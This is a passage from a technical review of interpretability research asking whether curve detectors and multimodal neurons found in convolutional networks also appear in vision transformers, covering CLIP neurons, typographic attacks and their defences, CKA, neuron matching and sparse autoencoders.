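Some existing measures come close to a common test. *Low latency vision transformers via large scale multi head attention* adapts a score for single convolutional filters to measure how well a single ViT head recognizes each label, and finds that each head performs best on a subset of labels. But labels are too coarse to capture curves or textures. Bozoukov's measure also has a counterpart for heads. According to *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers and used decoder weight norms to attribute features to heads. The results would depend on which dictionary the SAE learned, however.

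Drawn stimuli would avoid both problems. In either kind of layer, the output is a sum of vectors u_b, one per unit. For an attention layer, u_b is what head b adds to a token. For an Inception layer, it is the layer's activation vector with every neuron outside branch b set to zero. Experimenters would draw images that vary independently in colour, spatial frequency and the orientation of a curve. For each property q, they would calculate V_b(q), the share of the variance of u_b that comes from q. Using shares prevents a unit with large outputs from dominating every property. Nearly silent units should be left out, since their shares would be mostly noise. Then

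p_b(q) = V_b(q) / Σ_b′ V_b′(q),

N(q) = 1 / Σ_b p_b(q)².

N is the effective number of units that respond to the property. It is 1 if only one unit responds, and equals the number of units if all respond equally. If p is 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for four units, N is 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

Mixed3b would be the calibration case. Its N for curve orientation should be low, though edge detectors in other branches will keep it above 1. A property can be spread across more units in a layer with 12 heads than in one with four branches, so the fair comparison is between each trained network and untrained copies of itself.

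The experimenters would then retrain both networks several times and match units across runs by their values of p for all the properties. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares heads across training runs of language models by their attention matrices, which record where a head attends but not what it passes on. The vectors u_b reflect both. If early ViT heads repeatedly divided into colour, frequency and curve units, with N well below its untrained value, that would confirm the original finding in a network without branches. If N fell but the groupings changed from run to run, the heads would be specialized but would not share the pattern Voss and colleagues described.

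## Multimodal neurons in CLIP's vision transformers

Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors form in early layers, where networks trained on different tasks tend to compute similar features. Multimodal neurons are in the last layers of CLIP's image networks, close to the point where training compares images with captions, so they are the most likely of the four findings to depend on the training objective. CLIP's vision transformers learned from the same captions as its ResNets, which makes them a good place to test this.

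### One concept in three formats

In 2005, neuroscientists reported cells in the human brain that each responded to one person in any format. The best-known fired when a patient saw photographs or sketches of the actress Halle Berry, or her written name. Goh and colleagues found units in CLIP that behave in much the same way, and compared one of them with that cell and with a person detector in InceptionV1.

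| Format | Cell in a human brain | Neuron 244 of CLIP's RN50x4 | Neuron 483 of InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Halle Berry, also in costume | Spider-Man in costume, spiders | Faces of people |
| Drawings | Sketches of Halle Berry | Comics of Spider-Man, spider icons | No significant response |
| Written words | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and others | No significant response |

The InceptionV1 neuron shows that an image classifier can have a person detector that isn't multimodal, but not whether the difference from CLIP is due to captions, images or architecture.

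Goh and colleagues catalogued neurons from the final convolutional layer of four CLIP models. For each neuron, they looked at constructed images and at the dataset images and pictures of English words that activated it most. They found neurons for regions of the world, people, emotions, religions, holidays, brands, art styles, seasons and numbers of objects. One neuron, for example, fires for the colour yellow and for pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". They could interpret 38 neurons in a sample of 50. Another nine were polysemantic but partly interpretable, and three remained unexplained.

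One of the neurons that Goh and colleagues checked most carefully responds to Donald Trump. They sorted about 650 images by content without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. Of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, more than 90 percent were related to Trump. The neuron also responds, less strongly, to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. They therefore compare these neurons to topics, which include whatever people tend to mention together.

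Trump is the only person for whom OpenAI's researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model. Every model also has a neuron for Australia, but not all have one for the United Kingdom. A search in a vision transformer should therefore look for multimodal neurons in general, not for a neuron for one particular concept. A model can also recognize a concept without having an identifiable neuron for it. They reported that CLIP often recognizes photographs taken in San Francisco, although they could find no San Francisco neuron.

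Goh and colleagues describe CLIP's image network simply as a ResNet and don't discuss its vision transformers.

### Written labels that change a classification

If a neuron responds to both an object and its name, someone can mislead the model by writing that name on a different object, which Goh and colleagues call a typographic attack. They tested this by writing a short text at the same eight positions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, altering about 7 to 8 percent of the pixels, and counting how often the model's answer changed to the target class.

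| Written text | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

These rates are for a linear classifier trained on top of CLIP's image network, without captions. The classifier learned from photographs which activations indicate a waste container, and the written word "trash" evidently produces enough of the same activations to change the classification. This is good evidence that words and photographs share at least some directions in the network. The classifier could also have learned the lettering directly, since it may appear in some ImageNet photographs of waste containers, but this is a less likely explanation for "meow" and Siamese cats.

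Attacks that write a class name on the image are weaker evidence for multimodal neurons. Suppose CLIP's image vector is the sum of one part from the object and one from the lettering. For a photograph of a dog with "pizza" written on it, the object part adds 2 to the similarity with the caption "dog", and the lettering part adds 3 to the similarity with "pizza". The model then classifies the photograph as "pizza" even if it has no neuron that responds to both pizzas and the word. A separate route from letters in an image to the same letters in a caption is enough, and training reinforces such a route whenever a caption quotes a sign or title in the image.

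### What a vision transformer would have to show

The output of any successful CLIP model contains directions that respond to a concept in photographs, drawings and pictures of the word. For example, training moves photographs and drawings of pizzas towards the vector of the caption "pizza", and pictures of the word often end up near it too. Goh and colleagues set aside this match between the image and text networks as an expected result of training. It is more informative to test whether single neurons or autoencoder features inside the image network respond to one concept in all three formats.

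A multimodal neuron in a vision transformer could respond to pictures and words at the image patches or at the class token. At the patches, a feed-forward neuron could fire both where the image shows part of a pizza and where it shows lettering from the word "pizza". At the class token, a neuron could respond to either kind of information after attention heads bring each there separately. A search for multimodal neurons should therefore record activations at both the patches and the class token.

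It also needs suitable controls. Let R(c, f) be a unit's average response to concept c in format f. A strict score is

M = min over formats f of [ R(c, f) − max over other concepts c′ of R(c′, f) ].

The table applies the score to four hypothetical units. In each cell, the first number is the response to spiders in that format and the second is the strongest response to anything else.

| Unit | Photographs | Drawings | Written words | M |
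|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal spider neuron | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 |
| Spider detector | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Detector of any writing | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 3 | 0 |
| Detector of spiders and of words beginning with "sp" | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 0 |

The last unit is plausible because Goh and colleagues found a neuron in CLIP that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The control words should therefore include some with similar spelling, and the photographs and drawings should contain no text.

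Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (*Color in Visual-Language Models*, 2025) used a similar design to study colour in a CLIP model with a ResNet-like image network. They generated 495,000 images, each showing the name of one colour in letters of a second colour on a background of a third. The three colours in an image always differ, so a neuron that responds to the word "red", red letters and red backgrounds must respond to each separately. They found a small number of neurons that do this for some colour, including in fairly early layers. Other neurons responded to one colour word, to any word, or to a colour but not its name.

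With a white background, the model named the colour spelled out by the word in 81.1 percent of cases and the colour of the letters in only 16.7 percent, even though the prompt was about the letters. Since the images are synthetic and the design doesn't depend on convolution, researchers could run the same test on a vision transformer.

### Neurons for death and music

Ghiasi and colleagues provide the most direct look at single neurons in CLIP's vision transformers. They applied their visualization method to transformers with and without CLIP training. For one neuron in layer 10 of a CLIP transformer, the image the method constructed resembles skulls beside tombstones, and the photographs that activate the neuron most include bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. For another neuron, the constructed image shows a disco ball, and the photographs show boomboxes, speakers, a record player and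 a performer. The researchers interpret these as neurons for morbidity and music.

Other neurons correspond to phrases that people use in captions. One responds to scenes photographed from above, and another responds to many copies of the same object, whatever the object is. The second resembles the counting neurons that Goh and colleagues found in convolutional CLIP models. A neuron in layer 5 responds to images with sharp internal boundaries, such as before-and-after pictures.

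These neurons are similar to the topic-like neurons in CLIP's ResNets, because things that look quite different activate them. But the evidence is seven selected photographs for each of the two main neurons. What the photographs share could also be partly visual, since disco balls, records and speakers are all round, although a performer isn't.

The pictures also come from ImageNet, which consists mainly of photographs, so the experiment doesn't test responses to written words. These would be easy to test by measuring how the two neurons respond to pictures of the words "funeral" and "guitar" in several fonts, along with control words of similar length.

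### Following a neuron through later attention heads

Gandelsman and colleagues studied how feed-forward neurons in CLIP's vision transformers affect the output. They measured each neuron's "second-order effect", which passes from the neuron through each later attention head and from there directly to the output. They chose this measure because the neurons add very little to the output directly, and removing them reveals little about their roles. Many neurons encode the same concept, and the rest of the network compensates for the loss.

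For neuron n in layer ℓ and image I, it is

φ_n(I) = Σ_ℓ′>ℓ Σ_h Σ_i p_i(I) · a_i,ℓ′,h(I) · P W_ℓ′,h w_n.

Here p_i is the neuron's activation at token i, and w_n is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream for each unit of activation. The attention a, the head's matrix W and the projection P are the same as in the formula for CLIP's heads. Both formulas leave out normalization.

The vector P W w_n is the same for every image, so the image determines only how active the neuron is and how much attention each head gives to the patches where the neuron is active. If a neuron's activation is 2 at one patch and a later head gives that patch an attention weight of 0.1, the neuron adds 0.2 times this vector through that head.

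In CLIP's ViT-B/32, the neurons with the largest effects are in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers that contribute most to the output. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effects of all layer 9 neurons with their averages, ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6 percent. When they replaced the neurons' activations instead, which allowed later layers to compensate, accuracy fell only to 52.3 percent.

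Each neuron matters for only a small share of images. The researchers kept each neuron's effect on the less than 2 percent of images where it was largest and replaced it with its average on the rest, and accuracy barely changed. ImageNet's 1,000 classes have equal numbers of validation images, so 2 percent is as many images as 20 classes contain. A neuron this selective could respond to one broad topic or to several narrow ones.

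The researchers described each neuron in words. A neuron's effect points in roughly the same direction for every image, and that direction is in the same space as caption vectors, so they could approximate it with a weighted sum of the vectors for a few texts from a large pool. Some neurons seem to have a single theme. The top words for neuron 4 are "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", the kind of loose association that Goh and colleagues saw in the ResNets. Others are harder to summarize, such as neuron 2914, whose descriptions include a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff.

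There is no single figure for how many concepts one neuron represents. The researchers tried between 4 and 128 texts per neuron, and accuracy approached its original level with 128. However, those texts don't represent 128 separate concepts, because some overlap and others have negative weights.

The researchers also used this mixing to make the model misclassify images. They generated pictures of one object surrounded by things that share neurons with another object. The model classified an average of 22.7 out of 100 dog pictures as deer, compared with 0.3 when the surrounding things came from randomly chosen neurons. For four other pairs of classes, the method caused between 5 and 8 misclassifications per 100 pictures. Unrelated concepts that share neurons therefore affect CLIP's classifications, at least for some pairs.

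None of this shows that a neuron is multimodal in the original sense. The words describe the neuron's effect on the output, not what activates it. A neuron that pushes the output towards "snowy" might fire for snow, for the written word, or for both. The images on which a neuron has the largest effect match its description, but they come from ImageNet, and the study includes no test with pictures of words.

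These studies also don't show that vision transformers have more polysemantic neurons than ResNets. Goh and colleagues judged neurons in the final convolutional layer by eye, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues used an automatic method on neurons several steps from the output. A fair comparison would apply the same method to both architectures.

### Autoencoder features that steer the output

If neurons mix concepts, a multimodal feature could be spread over several of them. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer of CLIP's ViT-B/32. They set one feature at a time to a high value at every patch and measured how the model's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of about 5,000 concepts.

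Of 12,000 features in layer 11, 1,322 had a clear and concentrated effect. About 100 of them could move all the probability to one concept. For example, a dragon feature made the model classify any image as "dragon". In a sample of a quarter of all features and neurons in the layer, features could steer the output toward about 550 concepts, compared with about 50 for neurons. Similar proportions of features and neurons could steer the output, so the advantage comes mainly from the much larger number of features.

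The autoencoders were also less sparse than those for the language model GPT-2. A typical image patch activated 300 to 700 features, compared with 20 to 50 per token in GPT-2. Either an image patch contains more information than a token, or the autoencoder splits that information into too many features.

Joseph and colleagues also found features whose top images contain writing. Suppressing these features made the model more resistant to typographic attacks than earlier defences had. These features seem closer to detectors of any writing than to multimodal neurons, since a defence works best if it removes all words, whatever they mean.

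Steering shows what a feature does to the output, as Gandelsman and colleagues' text descriptions do for neurons. The dragon feature may respond to photographs of dragon statues, cartoons and the written word, or to only one of these. Joseph and colleagues released their autoencoders, so researchers could test this on new images without further training. The best features to test would be those that push the output toward a single concept.

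### Which parts of the network carry written words?

Typographic attacks also work on CLIP's vision transformers, where researchers know more about the mechanism behind these attacks than about multimodal neurons. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied five sizes of OpenCLIP transformers. They wrote the name of a wrong class at a random position on each photograph in a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They then trained two linear classifiers on the class token at every layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the written name.

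Accuracy on objects rose gradually from layer to layer. Accuracy on written names stayed low through the first half of the network, then rose sharply and ended above 99 percent in every model. The attention layers added the information about written names, and the feed-forward layers tended to make it slightly harder to read out.

A classifier can learn to tell 100 words apart by their shapes, so this alone doesn't show that the model connects a word with its meaning. It does show when information about the word reaches the class token. To find the heads that bring it there, Hufe and colleagues wrote text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and calculated, for each head,

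T = Σ_x ( Σ_t∈text A_t(x) / Σ_t A_t(x) ),

where A_t(x) is the attention from the class token to patch t in image x. The fraction is the share of the head's attention to patches that falls on the text. Most heads showed no preference, but a few in the second half of the network had scores more than two standard deviations above the average. The accuracy on written names began to rise only after the layers with these heads.

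Because the text was always at the bottom, a head that attends to the bottom of every image would also score highly. To guard against this, the researchers went down the ranking and switched off each head's contribution to the class token in turn, keeping the change only if it improved accuracy on photographs with misleading text at random positions. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by one percentage point.

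The final sets contained at most 10.1 percent of a model's heads. Switching off these heads raised accuracy on the attacked photographs by up to 22 points. Hufe and colleagues also tried leaving the heads on and increasing or decreasing their attention to the patches. The more attention the heads gave to the patches, the more effective the attacks were.

Two 2026 papers try to locate the parts of CLIP that make it vulnerable to typographic attacks. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* defines the task as finding the smallest "typographic reading circuit" whose removal protects the model without harming its performance on clean images. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* finds the relevant heads with few labels and changes their attention. Across five CLIP sizes and four benchmarks, this recovers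 up to 46.9 points of accuracy under attack.

These results confirm that the behaviour Goh and colleagues found in ResNets also occurs in vision transformers, and they trace much of it to a small set of heads. They don't confirm that vision transformers also have the multimodal neurons found in ResNets. Hufe and colleagues changed only what the heads add to the class token, so any neurons that recognize words at the patches stayed in place.

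Switching off the text heads had little effect on object recognition, which suggests that information about written words and about objects is still at least partly separate at the patches and is combined in the class token or the output. If neurons at the patches had already turned a pizza and the word "pizza" into the same signal, one would expect the same heads to carry both. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a head could pick out patches with writing and still pass on the same signal that other heads pass on for objects. But it makes the class token in the last few layers a good place to start looking for multimodal neurons.

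### Units in language models with the same name

Since 2023, several papers have used "multimodal neuron" differently, for neurons in the language models of systems such as LLaVA. In these systems, an image network converts a picture into vectors, and the language model processes these alongside the words of a question. LLaVA's image network comes from CLIP, but the neurons in these papers are not part of it.

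*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes neurons in a language model trained only on text that respond to particular image features and make related words more likely in the model's next prediction. In *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023) ranked the neurons of LLaVA and a similar system by how much each one raises the score of a noun in an image's caption, and called the highest-ranked neurons multimodal. Some neurons would rank highest even if none were multimodal, so the label depends on further tests, such as whether the same neurons rank highly for different images of the same thing.

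Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, used a definition of a multimodal neuron closer to the original. They recorded the activations of the 352,256 feed-forward neurons in LLaVA's language model on 23,000 pairs of images and descriptions. For each neuron, they took the 50 pairs that activated it most strongly and checked whether it was highly active on more than four image tokens and more than two text tokens. One neuron that met both conditions responds to the parts of an image that show doughnuts and to the word "doughnuts" in the description.

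A doughnut neuron in LLaVA is no evidence that CLIP's vision transformer has one, because the two models receive words differently. LLaVA's language model receives the word "doughnuts" as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it doesn't have to recognize letters. CLIP's vision transformer receives only pixels, so a neuron there has to respond to the shape of the letters in any font.

Ghiasi and colleagues add to the confusion by comparing key, query and value coordinates to multimodal neurons because the coordinates mix many concepts. Other researchers would call such coordinates polysemantic.

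### Training on text or architecture?

Several comparisons suggest that training on text matters more than architecture. Ghiasi and colleagues found neurons for abstract categories in CLIP's vision transformers but not in transformers trained only as classifiers. The models share an architecture, so the architecture alone does not produce these neurons. But CLIP's training images also differ from ImageNet, which could explain some of the difference. A model trained on few images of gravestones and zombies has little chance to learn to group them, with or without captions.

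Goh and colleagues had access to an earlier version of CLIP that learned to predict captions word by word instead of matching them to images, and its features seemed similar. If they are, CLIP's matching loss is not necessary to produce these features, and the captions themselves are a more likely cause.

In *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022) compared networks trained with and without text, keeping the architecture fixed at ResNet-50. They used brain scans of five people looking at 50 photographs. For each network, they measured how much its responses differed between each pair of photographs, and correlated these differences with those in the hippocampus, a region that contains cells like the one for Halle Berry. As a group, the networks trained with text matched the hippocampus better. Two of them had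 learned from far fewer images than CLIP, so the amount of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

This is only indirect support. The differences between individual networks, such as CLIP and an ordinary ResNet, were not statistically significant. The scans measure large groups of cells, and the test included no drawings or written words. A network with no multimodal neurons could still match the hippocampus better because it groups photographs by meaning.

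Sensitivity to written words appears in both of CLIP's architectures, which counts against convolution as the cause. I think text supervision is the best explanation for that behaviour and probably for the topic-like neurons too. I am less certain whether text supervision also gives vision transformers single neurons that respond to photographs, drawings and words, because none of these experiments tested one neuron on all three formats.

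The control would be a vision transformer trained on the same images as CLIP but without captions. Even that model might connect some words with pictures. For example, film posters show Spider-Man next to his name, and a model that learns which parts of an image belong together could associate the two. To rule this out, researchers would also have to remove the lettering from the training images.

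## Comparing whole models and changing one factor at a time

Most of the retests start from a known feature, such as a curve detector, and look for it in a vision transformer. Other studies measure how similar two whole networks are without choosing a feature in advance, so they can cover many more models, including pairs that differ in only one respect. But a similarity score doesn't identify the features that produce it.

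### Comparing layers through pairs of images

Two networks have no neurons in common, and their layers usually differ in width, so researchers can't compare activations number by number. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same images. They show m images to both networks and record the activations in matrices X and Y, with one row per image. The matrix K = XXᵀ then contains the dot product of every pair of images in the first layer, and L = YYᵀ contains the same for the second. After centering both matrices so that every row and column averages zero, which gives K′ and L′, the score is

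CKA = Σ_ij K′_ij L′_ij / ( √(Σ_ij K′_ij²) · √(Σ_ij L′_ij²) ).

CKA is the cosine similarity of the two matrices. It is 1 if the same pairs of images are similar in both layers, in the same proportions. Rotating a layer's activations leaves the dot products unchanged, so CKA doesn't depend on whether features line up with neurons.

Raghu and colleagues compared ResNets and vision transformers trained on the same 300 million labelled images. The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT's layers, and the upper half resembled the next third. The ViT's last layers did not closely resemble any part of the ResNet, probably because they work mainly on the class token. The ViT's lower and upper layers were also much more alike than the ResNet's. When the researchers trained ViTs without the residual connections in one block, the layers before and after that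 block were not very similar.

The correspondence between ResNet and ViT layers gives a rough idea of where to look for early features in a ViT. Convolutional networks have high-low frequency detectors about 30 percent of the way through. If the lower half of a ResNet corresponds to the lowest quarter of a ViT, the equivalent depth is about 15 percent, or the second of 12 layers. The supervised ViT's small curve features are at about that depth.

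But CKA can't tell us whether either family is there, because it gives most weight to whatever varies most. Suppose a layer has ten uncorrelated features with variance 1 and a curve family that occupies six coordinates with variance 0.1 each. A second layer has the same ten features and no curve family. The CKA between the layers is √(10/10.06), or 0.997. The curve family holds almost 6 percent of the first layer's variance, yet its absence lowers the score by only 0.003.

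### Local attention and the amount of data

Raghu and colleagues also measured how far each attention head attends, by averaging the distance between patches, weighted by attention. In the lowest layers of the ViTs trained on 300 million images, some heads attended to nearby patches and others to the whole image. When they trained the two largest models on ImageNet alone, the early layers did not learn to attend locally, and the models were much less accurate.

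To test whether attention distance affects the features, they took groups of first-layer heads, from the most local to the most global, and compared each group's output with the ResNet's lower layers. The most local heads' output was the most similar, and CKA fell steadily as the distance grew. Early global attention therefore produces features that a convolutional network's early layers lack.

This 2021 result suggested that local processing in a ViT depends on very large datasets, but later work complicates that. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared ViT-B/16 models from six training methods: class labels, captions (CLIP), two methods that match different views of an image (DINO and MoCo-v3), and two that reconstruct hidden parts of it (MAE and BEiT). All six models had local heads, including the DINO and MAE models, which learned from ImageNet without labels.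 Model size may explain part of the disagreement, since these models are smaller than the two that failed to learn local attention. The experiments with CutMix showed that the training recipe also matters.

The order of local and global processing varied too. In all six models, attention was fairly global in the first layers and became more local around layers 3 to 6. It then widened again in the models trained with labels, captions or matching views, but stayed more local in the two reconstruction models.

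The finding most relevant to circuits is that all six models contain what Walmer and colleagues call offset local attention heads. Each of these heads attends to a point next to the current patch in a fixed direction, such as to the left. A pair of them, one attending to the left neighbour and one to the right, could let a ViT tell an arch from a cup, although Walmer and colleagues did not connect these heads to any curve feature.

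### Matching individual neurons

*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) searches for single units that behave alike in different models. It covers five networks that analyse images (three ResNet-50s, trained with labels, with DINO and as part of CLIP, and two ViTs, trained with DINO and with MAE) and three that generate them (BigGAN, StyleGAN-2 and StyleGAN-XL).

A generator produces a set of images, and the other networks process them. For each pair of units, the method rescales the two activation maps to the same size and computes the Pearson correlation over all images and positions:

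r = Σ (a − ā)(b − b̄) / √( Σ (a − ā)² · Σ (b − b̄)² ).

Two units match if each is among the other's five most correlated units. A generator unit counts as shared only if it has a match in every model. With 1,600 images, this typically left about 50 concepts after the researchers grouped similar units. For the tench, a fish that often appears in an angler's hands, the concepts included the fish, the angler's head, hand and shirt, as well as contours, shading and skin tone.

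Fifty concepts is few compared with the 36,864 feed-forward neurons of a ViT-Base, but this doesn't give the share of neurons that any two models have in common, because one concept can include several units and the rule gets stricter with each additional model.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, investigated how the number of matches changes with model size. They used only transformers and a stricter rule, under which each neuron must be the other's single best match. For vision, they generated 50,000 images with diffusion transformers and compared neurons in these generators with neurons in OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio models. The number of matches followed a power law,

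R = c · x^α,

where x is the average number of neurons in the two models and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The vision models ranged from about 40,000 to 600,000 neurons. Over this 15-fold increase, the law implies four to seven times as many matches, so the matched share falls to between 26 and 44 percent of what it was. Untrained networks had very few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with size. This control makes it unlikely that the matching rule produced the trend.

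Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with a model of limited capacity. Features have importance proportional to r^−β, where r is a feature's rank and β is greater than 1. The network has a budget, proportional to its number of neurons N, for isolating features in single neurons. The best way to spend it gives feature r a ratio of signal to interference of

s_r = max(0, (r₀/r)^β − 1),

where r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). With β = 2 and r₀ = 100, feature 50 has a ratio of 3, and every feature from rank 100 onwards has zero. Four times as many neurons would double r₀ to 200, which raises feature 50 to 15 and feature 100 to 3. The important features get cleaner neurons, and the rest stay mixed together in ways that differ from model to model.

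In line with this, as OpenCLIP models got larger, the share of neurons judged to have one coherent meaning rose among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones. A language model made these judgments from the images that activated each neuron. If the explanation is right, two networks could both represent a feature without having a matching neuron for it. Failing to match InceptionV1's curve neurons in a ViT would then be weak evidence that the ViT doesn't represent curves.

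### How different features can match

The opposite error is also possible. Olah and colleagues give the example of detectors for fur texture and for dogs' bodies. How strongly these units correlate depends on the images. Suppose the first unit has activation 1 wherever there is fur and 0 elsewhere, and the second does the same for dogs' bodies. The table gives their correlation on three made-up sets of 1,000 patches.

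| Image set | Fur on a dog | Fur without a dog | Dog without visible fur | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied photographs | 100 | 30 | 0 | 870 | 0.86 |
| Photographs of one furry breed | 600 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 1.00 |
| Images that vary both separately | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0 |

Requiring each unit to be the other's best match doesn't solve this. If one network has only the fur detector and the other has only the dog detector, the two may well be each other's best match. More photographs wouldn't help unless they include fur without dogs or dogs without visible fur.

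The second row is close to what *Rosetta Neurons* does, since it builds many of its dictionaries from images of a single class, such as the Briard, a long-haired dog breed. The paper warns about spurious correlations. In one example, units in StyleGAN-XL and the DINO ResNet both responded where a dog's tongue would normally be, though the tongue wasn't visible in the image, so they may detect the surroundings of a tongue rather than the tongue itself.

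The same confusion can arise with curves. A unit that responds to the rims of cups and one that responds to upward curves would correlate strongly on photographs of kitchens. A matching study can therefore suggest candidates, but a test with drawn stimuli (the table's last row) has to confirm them.

### One dictionary for three vision transformers

Features that are spread over several neurons need a different kind of matching. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary on the last layers of three vision transformers: DINOv2, a supervised ViT, and SigLIP, which learned from images and captions as CLIP did. Each model i has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share one list of 6,144 features. At each training step, the method picks one model at random, encodes its activations A_i as a sparse code z, and uses z to reconstruct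 the activations of all three. The loss is

Σ_j ‖A_j − z D_j‖,

where D_j is the decoder for model j. A feature reduces this loss most if it helps to reconstruct every model, so the method favours shared features from the start.

Thasarathan and colleagues found more than a thousand features that fired about equally often in all three models. This alone is weak evidence that the models share features, because a feature could fire 1,000 times in each model and never at the same patch. They therefore also calculated the percentage of a feature's firings in one model that coincided with firings in both of the others. For roughly the 100 features they ranked most important, it was between 50 and 80 percent. On average, it was 34 percent for SigLIP, 33 percent for the supervised ViT and 27 percent for DINOv2.

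Next, they trained a separate autoencoder on each model and looked for the shared features among its features. Between 23 percent (SigLIP) and 38 percent (the supervised ViT) of the shared features had a counterpart whose direction matched with a cosine similarity above 0.5, while no random directions did. The unmatched features may be real ones that ordinary autoencoders miss, or products of the joint training. A low overlap is hard to interpret because autoencoders that differ only in their starting weights can learn mostly different features.

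One of the shared features responds to curves, and it responded more strongly in DINOv2 than in the other two models, especially to large curves. This suggests that curve features are not limited to the supervised ViT where the Yonsei group found them. But it is one feature in the last layer, with no tuning curves, so it can't show whether each model has a family of curve features that covers all orientations.

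Some features appeared mainly in one model. The DINOv2-specific features responded to lines running towards a vanishing point, the tilt of a scene, or the top face of a box. Some SigLIP-specific features fired for both the visual and the written form of the same thing. These resemble the multimodal neurons in CLIP's ResNets, but training on captions is expected to produce such features so close to the output. Finding them a few layers earlier would be more informative.

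All three models are transformers, so the study can't show which features are common to all vision models and which are specific to transformers. Adding a convolutional network to the same dictionary would be a natural extension.

### When features form during training

Matching studies usually compare finished models. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) instead followed features through the training of one small supervised ViT, with 12 layers and vectors of length 192. They trained it on ImageNet for 300 passes through the data and repeated the experiment on a dataset with fewer, broader classes. For many combinations of layer and training stage, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 960 features on the class token.

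To look for a feature in another layer or stage, they ranked the test images by the feature's activation and correlated this ranking with two others. The first came from applying the same autoencoder to the other layer or stage, and the second from the best-matching feature of an autoencoder trained there. They used the higher correlation as the feature's score. From these scores, they calculated the average layer at which each feature was most detectable at each stage, and counted a feature as migrating if this average moved by more than one layer.

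Most migration happened early in training and went towards earlier layers, by up to about 2.5 layers on average for some starting points. No more than about 4 percent of features ever migrated towards deeper layers. Deeper layers settled first, and early layers remained less stable. The features also became more specific: 70 of 825 active features responded mainly to one class after one pass through the data, compared with 461 of 1,406 at the end of training.

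The layer containing a feature can change as a model trains. Two ViTs could have the same feature in different layers because one trained for longer, so tests of universality should search all layers. A model whose training stopped early might appear to lack a feature if we check only the layer where a fully trained model has it.

The study doesn't show when curve detectors form, because the researchers analysed only the class token, not the patches. Their method also relies on correlations, so an early fur feature that turned into a dog feature could count as one feature that persisted. They call for tests with more random starting weights and other training objectives.

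### Same training, different architecture

The largest set of controlled comparisons is by Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They analysed 162 models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. For each model, they calculated the similarity of every pair among 22,248 photographs of objects, using the layer before the output. They then approximated this table S with 50 dimensions that contain no negative numbers:

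S ≈ WWᵀ.

Each column of W is a dimension and gives every photograph a score. For every two models, the researchers matched the dimensions one to one and used the squared cosine to measure each matched pair's agreement. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its matches in the other 161 models, corrected for chance. Universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, and was close to 0 for untrained networks and raw pixels.

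To isolate the effect of architecture, Mahner and colleagues compared 64 models trained to classify ImageNet: 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers, six MLP-Mixers (which use neither convolution nor attention) and three hybrids. Average scores did not differ significantly across architectures. Architecture accounted for an estimated 7 percent of the variance, though the confidence interval reaches 29 percent.

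Transformers and convolutional networks can score equally without sharing the same dimensions, but if most dimensions were specific to one architecture, transformers would probably have scored clearly lower. A dimension that all 51 transformers shared and no other model had could score at most 50/161, or 0.31, while one that only the convolutional networks shared could reach 98/161, or 0.61.

The result applies to broad groupings such as animals or food. Human raters mostly saw shared objects or concepts in the most universal dimensions, and dimensions that capture only visual properties were no more common among these than among the others. The best evidence in *Zoom In* was for low-level features such as curves, but 50 dimensions per model are too few to isolate a curve detector.

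*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) compared ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers, with a ViT of nearly the same size. The study used a supervised and a CLIP version of each, and both CLIP models learned from the same 400 million image-text pairs.

| | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet accuracy | 85.5% | 85.5% |
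| CLIP, ImageNet accuracy without further training | 66.3% | 67.0% |

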